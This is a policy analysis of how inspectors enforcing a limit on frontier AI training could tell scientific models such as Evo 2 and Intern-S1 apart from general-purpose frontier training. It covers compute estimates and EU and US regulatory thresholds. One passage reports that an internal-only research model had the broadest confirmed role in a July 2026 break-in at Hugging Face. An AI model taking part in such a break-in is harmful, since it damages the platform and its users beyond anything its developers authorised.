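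An inspector who can open the data can learn more from them. An operator could disguise English as DNA by writing each character as four DNA letters, but the text would then take about 16 times as many tokens as in a normal language model. A biologist could also see that the sequences contained no recognisable genes, whereas even DNA from newly discovered species should contain relatives of known genes.

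The finished model may be the best evidence. Evo 2 can continue a stretch of DNA, but it can't hold a conversation or write software. An inspector with the parameters could test the model on English text. Poor results would show that the declared model is a domain model, though the inspector would still have to connect it to the chips that supposedly trained it.

Inspectors have to test for general abilities, because biological ability no longer distinguishes a domain model from a general-purpose one. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins. In the first laboratory test, 35 of 322 designs attached to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, so a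 language model did not produce this result alone. Even so, a set of working proteins would not prove to an inspector that an operator's chips trained a protein model.

Some models combine the two. AiSeek's *Hugging Face releases 14 billion-parameter Carbon-X* (2026) describes a DNA model built on the general language model Qwen3-14B, which lets researchers ask about sequences in everyday language. A test for general abilities would flag Carbon-X even if the operator had only added DNA training to a model that someone else had made. The inspector therefore has to find out how much of such a model's training took place on the operator's chips.

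### What outsiders can check about Evo 2

Evo 2 is documented about as well as an inspector could hope. Brixi and colleagues released the parameters, training code and data, so anyone can count the parameters in the model file and the 8.84 trillion letters in the dataset. The paper reports about 516,000 training steps of 16.8 million tokens each, which comes to 8.7 trillion tokens. The long-sequence stages add 0.6 trillion, bringing the total to the stated 9.3 trillion.

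The paper divides the 8.7 trillion tokens into two stages of 6.6 trillion and 1.1 trillion, which add up to only 7.7 trillion. This is most likely a misprint, since the step count supports the larger total. But training on the missing trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as all of ESMC's training, so in an inspection someone would have to check the original logs.

Outsiders can also test whether the model's behavior fits its declared training data. Brixi and colleagues left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Evo 2 does badly on such viruses, and its attempts to complete proteins from human viruses were close to random. This supports the description of what the data contained, but it is weaker evidence of how much data was used, because a model trained on somewhat less might behave in much the same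 way.

The cluster is the least publicly documented part. According to the Arc Institute, training took several months on more than 2,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 of these chips could do 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 days. If "several months" means three, they could have done about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves almost 4 × 10²⁴ unexplained, more than it took to train DeepSeek V3.

There is no reason to think that anyone secretly trained a language model. As with the weather models, slow code and trial runs may explain much of the gap, though the two smaller versions of Evo 2 account for only about 10²³ FLOP. To explain the rest, an inspector would need records that a scientific paper normally leaves out:

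- cluster logs showing which chips ran which job, and when
- a list of failed, abandoned and trial runs
- saved copies of the model from different points in training
- measurements of how fast the program ran

Outsiders could estimate the speed by running the public code on a few H100s, but they could not reconstruct the abandoned runs, even by repeating the whole training run. Repeating it would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run would cost in the high millions of dollars.

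Open models also make it easier to write a false declaration. A dishonest operator could use the chips for three weeks to train something else, then download Evo 2, fine-tune it slightly and present it as the result of that work, along with real code and data. An inspector should therefore give little weight to a finished model that closely resembles a public one.

Few developers publish as much as the Arc Institute. In Epoch AI's database, 46% of the models have public training data, 28% have public training code and 23% have public parameters. Basecamp Research trained EDEN entirely on its proprietary database, so an inspector could check the data only with the company's cooperation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Artificial intelligence for biology* (2026), calls for transparent reporting standards so that others can reproduce and compare results. Such standards might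 also help inspectors, particularly if they covered the computing records.

### Misuse risk within honest science

Suppose an inspector establishes that a cluster was used only to train a genome model. The operator has complied with a limit on frontier training, but the model could still be dangerous. A genome model that helps researchers design a gene therapy may also help someone alter a virus, whatever the developer intended.

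Training computation is a poor guide to this danger, as with other specialised tools, and Epoch AI thinks it may matter even less for misuse than for biological ability in general. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, similarly describes biological data as the leading indicator of new capabilities. Epoch AI's database includes 38 models that were trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A small model trained on detailed data about viruses could be riskier than Evo 2, which was not trained on viruses that infect people. The revoked US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for biological models, but a small model would still have fallen below it.

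Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the models in its database. The share was 95% for frontier language models, which the database includes because they can do biology, and 1.4% for the rest. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment. Many of the others may be too narrow to need one, so a missing assessment does not mean that a model is dangerous. But an inspector could not assume that a scientific laboratory had considered the risk.

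The safeguards that do exist may not last. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task could restore what they left out of Evo 2. The parameters are public, so anyone with suitable virus data and some chips could try, and the Arc Institute could not recall copies of the model. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Teran considers safeguards on open models unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

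The researchers' case for openness is also strong. Brixi and colleagues argue that open models let others examine, reproduce and build on the work. Biologists rely heavily on being able to fine-tune such models, and 58 models in Epoch AI's database build on ESM-2 alone. Biohub's Priscilla Chan argues that free tools will bring personalised cures sooner. A small university group could not afford to train a model like Evo 2 and would probably have to do without one if Evo 2 were not public.

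Keeping a model closed may also protect less than it used to. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A model like that could help someone rebuild a small tool from its description. They would still need the chips to train another Evo 2, so withholding the parameters should make more difference for the largest models.

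Managed access is a compromise. NTI notes that a growing number of companies offer biological design through websites or programming interfaces without releasing the parameters. Anthropic blocked protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, while it prepared a programme for vetted scientists (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). Governments can also act later, when customers order DNA. A bill that two US senators introduced in February 2026 would require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen the sequences and check who their customers are. This could stop some dangerous designs, whichever model produced them.

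A limit on frontier training would not need to settle this dispute, but its inspectors would encounter it. Biological models are easiest to verify when anyone can download them, but public release may be the worst option for a risky model. Inspectors need only access, so a laboratory could let a few of them examine the data and test the model on its premises while keeping both private. Other countries would then have to trust those inspectors, because they could not download the model and count its parameters themselves, as anyone can with Evo 2.

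## General-purpose models trained for science or on scientific supercomputers

Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 for scientific research. It can plan how to make a molecule and predict whether a crystal is stable, but it can also write software, solve competition mathematics problems and hold a conversation. An inspector therefore could not tell it from a chatbot by testing it in English, as they could with Evo 2. An operator could truthfully declare that a cluster had trained it for science, even though the result was a general-purpose model.

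### Intern-S1 and its successor

*Intern-S1* (2025) describes how the laboratory started with Qwen3-235B, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added components that process scientific data. One turns images such as weather maps into tokens, and another does this for measurements over time, such as seismic waves. The program that splits text into tokens uses separate rules for protein sequences and molecular formulas. All these tokens then go through the same language model.

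Intern-S1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active for each token. The laboratory continued its training on 5 trillion tokens of text, more than 2.5 trillion of them from scientific fields:

6 × 28 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A later training stage on images and text used about 250 billion tokens and added only 4 × 10²² FLOP. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, would add more. If the inspector's 1,000 chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they could do the 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP in about three and a half weeks.

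Alibaba did most of the computation behind the finished model. It trained Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times what the Shanghai laboratory added. A rule that counted only new training would leave out Alibaba's computation, and an operator could also get around such a rule by building a large model in several steps, each below the threshold.

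*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that the same laboratory made by adding experts to Intern-S1 and training it on 6 trillion more tokens. Each token still goes through eight experts, so the active parameters are probably close to 28 billion and the added training took about 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who used all trillion parameters in the formula would get 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that this training had passed the European threshold of 10²⁵.

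The laboratory had a scientific reason for making the model general. Its researchers report that a large general model trained jointly on many fields outperformed specialised models on several tasks, even when the scientific training data were similar. They chose these comparisons themselves, and weather services still get excellent forecasts from small specialised models. But if the finding holds more widely, a chemist who wants the best tool for chemistry will have an honest reason to train a large general-purpose model.

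From the beginning, the laboratory's researchers presented Intern-S1 both as a tool for science and as "a step further toward Artificial General Intelligence". Either purpose would be an accurate entry on a declaration with a single box for it.

### General models on scientific supercomputers

Apertus is an open multilingual language model that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a supercomputer with Nvidia GH200 chips. Its connection to science, unlike Intern-S1's, comes more from the supercomputer and the funding than from the model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) calls Alps one of Europe's largest systems for open science. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre for the work on Alps.

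The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, mostly web text in more than 1,000 languages, along with code and mathematics. Every parameter is active for every token, so the usual formula applies:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is as much training compute as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 used, and nearly three times as much as Evo 2. On 1,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, the run would take about six months.

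If the supercomputing centre had to explain this chip use to an inspector, it could truthfully answer that academics did the work on a machine for open science, with computing time that a scientific body had granted. The inspector would not learn from this answer that the chips had trained a general language model. Coles and colleagues state this aim openly and connect it with governments' wish for AI that complies with local data rules and represents local cultures. A less open operator could leave this aim out without saying anything false.

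Coles and colleagues had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network before a machine built for scientific computing could support such a long training run. Similar changes to another supercomputer might give an inspector evidence against an operator's claim that it ran only simulations. But training a large genome model could require the same changes, so they would not help the inspector check a claim that the operator was training a domain model.

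Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has a project called AuroraGPT, named after its supercomputer Aurora, to develop language models for scientists. Aurora can train any kind of language model, not only scientific ones. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) reports training a family of models called Mula there, some of them on trillions of tokens. The largest has 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. Training it on each trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is modest for a model with so many parameters.

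The largest Mula model ran on up to 12,288 GPU tiles. Aurora's GPUs have two tiles each, so this was 6,144 GPUs, or just under a tenth of the machine. Scaling efficiency from 384 to 12,288 tiles was about 90%, so 32 times as many tiles did the work about 29 times as fast.

Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs each. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model trained there, lists each GPU's peak speed as 458 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The whole machine could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilisation, or in about two months at the 7% that ORBIT achieved on Frontier. Scientific supercomputers are now large enough to justify an inspector asking what each long run trained, whatever the laboratory's mission.

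### The Genesis Mission

The US government is combining scientific computing with general AI on a much larger scale. The Genesis Mission, which began with an executive order in November 2025, aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy leads it, and more than a dozen federal agencies now take part. The department had chosen 297 projects by October 2026, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

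The mission includes many machines and models. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) reported in November that Lux, an AMD system at Oak Ridge, was the first of the mission's purpose-built supercomputers to go live. In a March presentation, the Department of Energy (2026) also listed Doudna, as well as Equinox and Solstice, which it is developing with Oracle and Nvidia.

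The mission's best-described general model may not run on any of these. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science, whose parameters anyone can download, starting with Genesis-Science-1. The American company Arcee AI is responsible for obtaining the chips and training the model, according to its *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). The national laboratories provide scientific data, set representative tasks and check the results. An inspector might therefore find this scientific model in a commercial data centre, unlike the general model Apertus, which came from a scientific one.

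Genesis-Science-1 is meant to carry out whole research workflows. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives the example of a researcher who inherits old Fortran code, a half-finished set of simulations and conflicting logs. The plan is to train the model in realistic copies of such situations, where it must choose which result to trust, run the next test and recover when a tool fails. The tools include Python, C++, command lines and notebooks.

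These skills would be useful to almost any software company. Arcee and the department are honest in calling the model scientific, since scientists will judge its work and the tasks come from their laboratories. But a model that can repair unfamiliar code, plan a long series of steps and write up the result probably has general abilities too.

The planned release covers the parameters, a technical report and some of the training environments, but the full training data is not listed. Outsiders could test such a model and count its parameters, but they could not check the data mix as they can for Evo 2. The department asks for transparent provenance for open-weight models contributed by other organisations, which would help an inspector find out how much training those models had already received.

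The mission also publishes smaller components. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, experts from all 17 national laboratories are assembling a shared library of models and AI agents, with open tools to test whether each model is safe, scientifically valid and able to generalise. The department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* states that the American Science Cloud will host and distribute models and data.

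Frontier developers are formal partners in the Genesis Mission, a national science programme. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. If a role in such a programme were enough to support a scientific-purpose claim, several of the companies that a limit on frontier training would target could already make one.

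### Frontier models as scientific tools

Evidence would also support such a claim, because researchers now test AI agents on physics research. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well agents solve theoretical problems on their own, and the tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) cover research from beginning to end. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, typically took about an hour and cost about $15 per FrontierPhysics task.

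*PHYRD* (2026) scores the quality of models' work, rather than its time or cost, on tasks that involve reproducing and extending theoretical physics research. On 28 of the tasks, with tools allowed, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 141 out of 148 and the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 139. Both are general-purpose models, unlike Walrus, a domain model that cannot read papers.

General models have not replaced every specialised one. A weather service would still use a domain model for tomorrow's forecast, and OpenAI's protein designs depended on specialised models. But in fields where much of the work is reading, deriving and programming, a frontier language model may now be the best scientific tool available, so its developer could honestly say that the next model is for science.

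A limit with an exception for scientific purposes would therefore exempt frontier training itself. Requiring proof of scientific use wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could point to physicists who use the model every day. The drafters could require that science be the only purpose, but then a laboratory that trained a model for chemists and also let its office staff use it would lose the exemption. The developer could still qualify by setting up a science division to train the model and deciding on other uses later.

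### Frontier training below 10²⁶ FLOP

Size may not reliably distinguish frontier training from other training, even when its purpose is scientific. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computation is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

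Most of these models would therefore have been below the main reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. The European threshold is ten times lower and may well cover them. Kaplan gave only an upper limit, so a model below it could have used, for example, 2 × 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, such a model would have used nine times as much computation as Evo 2, and at the upper limit about 44 times as much. It would have used between about 3 and 16 times as much as Apertus. Epoch AI's estimate that the largest biological models use around a hundredth of the computation of frontier models therefore looks too low for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

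The gap from weather models is still large, and an inspector can still dismiss the idea that a run of 10²³ FLOP trained a new frontier model from scratch. But the run could have fine-tuned an existing one, as the history of Intern-S1 suggests.

Better algorithms will probably keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. If that amount fell to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about as much computation as Evo 2 in three and a half years. Frontier models would be more capable by then, so such a run might no longer count as frontier training. But if states had chosen the limit because of what today's models can do, a run the size of Evo 2's would be enough to break it, and inspectors couldn't detect the violation from the run's size.

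Size is also a less useful sign of where frontier training could take place. On paper, Aurora could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days at 40% utilisation, so an inspector could not assume that frontier training can happen only in the largest commercial data centres.

### Purpose, data and capability as tests

Training a model can be frontier training even if the model is small or intended for science, so the drafters of an agreement would have to define what makes a model scientific. They could base the definition on the model's intended purpose, its training data or its capabilities after training.

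American export officials relied heavily on a test of purpose, asking what a supercomputer was for and who would use it. Operators would probably prefer this test, because it requires them to reveal the least. It can also be applied before training starts. But it exempts Intern-S1 and Genesis-Science-1 at any size, and it would exempt a frontier developer that described its scientific plans convincingly enough. It gives an odd result for Apertus, because the same language model might fail if built for the Swiss public but would pass if built for Swiss researchers.

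A data test would exempt a model if its training data came from science. The revoked US executive order instead applied a stricter threshold to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biosecurity researchers who see data as the main source of new biological capabilities also have reason to favour classifying models by their data. This works well for Evo 2 or GraphCast, because an auditor who opens the training files will find DNA sequences or wind speeds.

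The test can work badly when the data are text, as Intern-S1 shows. Slightly more than half of its added training data, 2.5 trillion tokens, counts as scientific, so it would pass a 50% cut-off. If the inspector included the training of Qwen3, those tokens would be only about 6% of the total, plus whatever science Alibaba's own data contained. The "scientific" label is also imprecise. To find scientific pages on the web, the laboratory trained classifiers that raised the share of pages from the intended field from about 2% to 50%, according to people who checked the results, so up to half of the selected pages may have been about something else.

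The share of training data that counts as scientific depends on whether an inspector measures it in tokens or characters. Intern-S1's tokeniser fits up to 70% more characters of a molecular formula into each token than other models' tokenisers do. The same chemistry files would therefore take up to about 40% fewer tokens, and would make up a smaller share of the data if measured in tokens.

A higher cut-off would not solve the deeper problem that a model trained only on journal articles, textbooks and research software would still learn to read, argue and program. The laboratory even rewrote entries from chemical databases as grammatical sentences to help Intern-S1-Pro learn from them. A better data test would be based on the form of the data and exempt only models trained on almost no ordinary language or computer code. That would exempt Evo 2 and the weather models but none of the language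 models in this section.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines frontier AI by capability, and EU law's criteria also include whether a model can do a wide range of tasks. AI developers use capability in their own safety rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons. To test for such an ability, evaluators can have beginners attempt a simulated version of the task with and without the model and compare their success rates.

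That kind of test measures how dangerous a model is, not how general it is, so a small virus model could fail it while a harmless chatbot passes. To enforce a limit on frontier training, an inspector would have to measure how many unrelated things a model can do and how well it does them. Apertus is a general-purpose model but not a frontier one, since it used no more computation than Llama 3 and is far behind the best models of late 2026.

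Measuring how well a model performs is harder. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each extra point means the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. This is a serious problem for a rule such as "no more than 10% better than today's models". It matters less for a rule that compares a model with named reference models on agreed tasks, because the inspector only needs to know which did better. Developers and inspectors could still disagree about which tasks to use.

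A capability test also comes late, because the inspector can apply it in full only once there is a model to examine. By then, the training that the limit was meant to prevent may be over. Testing saved copies during training would give earlier warning, provided the operator handed over the genuine ones.

The table shows whether each test would exempt a model as scientific. The data test here is the version that looks for ordinary language and code, and the capability test is the version that exempts only narrow models.

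| Model | Purpose | Data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro | Yes | No | No |
| AuroraGPT | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Apertus | Doubtful | No | No |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | If its developer claims it | No | No |

The data and capability tests give the same result for all of these, which suggests using the data test to approve a run and the capability test to check the resulting model. The tests could give different results for a model like Carbon-X if an inspector looked only at the DNA data its developers added and ignored the earlier training on language.

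Denying Intern-S1 an exemption would hinder honest scientists little at present, because an exemption matters only to a run that is over the limit. The training behind Intern-S1-Pro, including that of Qwen3 and Intern-S1, comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have allowed it without an exemption. Scientists would be hindered more if the cap were lower, or if laboratories came to need much larger general models for their research.

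## How European and American rules treat scientific models

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have already decided how to treat scientific models, though none of their rules limits how much anyone may train. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and mostly leaves specialised scientific models alone. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set stricter rules for models trained on biological sequences than for any others.

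### The European test for a general-purpose model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A developer can't easily tell from this whether the law covers a particular model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler first test. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

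- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text

The Commission, the EU's executive body, chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual formula, training a model of that size would take that much computation after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed a different figure. It dropped some smaller models from its reference examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research, and it did not think the law was meant for such models.

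The Commission justifies the second condition by arguing that no other kind of output brings as wide a range of abilities as language, which models can use to communicate, store knowledge and reason. "Text" includes computer code.

The test is only indicative, and a model's classification ultimately depends on how general it is. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both conditions, because it uses enough compute and generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if it can do nothing else well. Conversely, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be general.

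One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" with 10²⁴ FLOP. This is ten times the threshold, but the model fails the first test because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text. Being good at only a narrow set of tasks would confirm that it is not general-purpose. Both copies of WeatherNext 3 together would have used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, even at their chips' peak speed. The same reasoning would apply to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

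The Commission's examples include no genome or protein model, but Evo 2 is probably also outside the definition of a general-purpose model. A lawyer might call the strings of DNA letters it generates text, but the Commission singled out language because people can use it to hold a conversation or explain an argument, which they can't do with DNA letters. Evo 2 has several uses within biology, but the Commission's example treats the modelling of physical systems as narrow even though that is a broad field too.

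### What a provider has to show

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU's economy and society. The provider, normally the company that developed the model, then has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider of a weather model trained with that much computation would have none of these duties, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models.

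The threshold is an imperfect measure of capability even for language models. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that the link between computation in the main training run and capability has weakened. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

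The count is cumulative, so if a developer starts from someone else's parameters, the computation used to produce those parameters counts too. Including Alibaba's training of Qwen3 would bring Intern-S1's total to about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by building a large model in several steps. But the rule leaves a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, because the developer doesn't have to count the computation that went into the imitated model.

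A separate rule determines who has to file the documents for a modified model. The European Commission normally treats a developer who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on Intern-S1 took about 18% of the computation Alibaba used to train Qwen3, so it would probably be below the threshold. Adding the laboratory's second round of training, for Intern-S1-Pro, would raise the figure to about 40%. The outcome could depend on whether the Commission adds the two rounds together or compares each with the model it started from.

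The developer of a weather model decides for itself that the model is outside the rules. It does not have to file anything, and nobody routinely checks its decision. The provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of the training content and keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence may skip some of the documentation, but they still have to publish the summary.

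A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. Providers submit the notice through a secure online platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

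A provider can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof. It would have to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's size, its training data and the tools it will use. A scientific purpose alone would be a weak argument, because it does not change what the model can do. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

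### The exclusions for research

The Act's exclusions depend more on purpose. The law does not apply to AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service.

The word "sole" makes the first exclusion narrow. Intern-S1's developers would struggle to show that science was its only purpose, because they also present it as a step towards general AI. A developer who publishes such a model could support the claim of a purely scientific purpose with a research-only licence, but would then lose the open-source exemptions under the Commission's guidelines. A fully open licence would keep those exemptions but let anyone use the model for any purpose.

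The second exclusion could matter more for frontier training, because a company might train a very capable model and never release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that the Act excludes research and testing before internal use, but covers internal use itself unless the developer built and used the model only for scientific research. The Commission's guidelines address part of the question by treating a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

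In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act, and points to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, so its effects reached outside the company even though it was a research model.

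AI companies increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones, and they could call this scientific research too. If the Act's research exclusion covered that work, a company could keep its most advanced model outside the Act as long as it used the model for nothing else. That would be a serious loophole in a limit on frontier training.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps both research exclusions and the definition of a general-purpose model. According to an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The 10²⁵ presumption had applied since August 2025, so it should still apply.

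Enforcement is the larger change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The American order and its line for biology

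Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US government on how they developed, secured and tested certain models. Until the Commerce Department wrote a fuller definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The general American threshold depended only on the amount of computation used in training. A weather model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have met it, whereas the European rules would not cover such a model however much computation its training used. The lower threshold reflected concern that specialised biological models could be misused.

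Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, found that the protein model xTrimo had used six times the lower threshold and that over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of it. The order was no longer in force when the Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, but that model used about 22 times the threshold.

Epoch AI also identified a gap created by the word "primarily". The language model Galactica took more than 10²³ operations to train, and its data included protein and genome databases, but most of the data was text, so the stricter threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens, and that public databases held about seven billion protein sequences. At 300 amino acids each, those sequences would come to 2.1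 trillion tokens, or about a fifth of the training data. A developer could have trained such a model on all of them without having to report it under either threshold.

Adding ordinary text to a biological model's training data therefore has opposite effects under the two rules. In Europe it could bring the model into scope, because the model might learn to generate language. Under the American order it could have taken the model out of scope, because the data would no longer have been mainly biological. A model like Carbon-X, which adds DNA training to a general language model, shows how easily a developer's model could fall inside or outside the scope of either rule.

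Two newer state laws have no separate threshold for biology. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a weather or genome model would fall outside the law, however large.

SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only internally. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. But "large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so this duty would not normally apply to a national laboratory or university, whatever models it trained.

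New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, which would have included a large enough weather model. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill that December narrowed its definitions, bringing them close to California's.

### Three models under each rule

The table shows how the rules apply to three models from the earlier sections if their developers offer them on the EU market and cannot use the research exclusions.

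| Rule | WeatherNext 3 (weather) | Evo 2 (genome) | Intern-S1 (language, for science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose test | Outside | Probably outside | Covered |
| EU presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside at any size | Probably outside at any size | Below the line |
| US order, general line at 10²⁶ (revoked) | Below the line | Below the line | Below the line |
| US order, biological line at 10²³ (revoked) | Does not apply | Covered | Does not apply |
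| California and New York | Outside at any size | Outside at any size | Below the line |

The EU rules cover only the language model, the American order would have covered only the genome model, and the state laws cover none of the three. The first two results fit the rules' purposes, because the EU was concerned with models that many other companies build into their products, and the American order was partly about biological weapons.

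The European test is the better starting point for a limit on frontier training because it is based on general ability. Drafters who also wanted to control dangerous biological models would need a separate rule. The American experience suggests basing that rule on the amount of biological data rather than its share of the training data, so that a developer could not avoid the rule by adding text.

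### Why an agreement between states would need different rules

The AI Act regulates products. A provider that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must do more paperwork and safety work but may still train and sell the model. If a company wrongly decides that its model is outside the rules, the Commission can correct this later by demanding the documents or ordering the model off the market. Under a limit between states, the training itself would be the violation. Even if the model was later ruled not really scientific, the other state would still know how to run it.

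The Commission also has power over companies that a foreign inspector would not have over a government. A company that wants European customers has a strong reason to answer the Commission's questions, and it can go to court if it thinks the Commission is wrong. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments had good reasons to keep these systems out of a consumer market law, but rival states would worry about them most.

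Another difference is what the developer has to count. The European Commission accepts estimates of training computation within 30%. At the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Evo 2's entire training. Developers may also leave out failed experiments, tests of the finished model and arithmetic repeated to save memory. These omissions are reasonable when the figure is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, but an inspector accounting for chip time would need to know about all of them.

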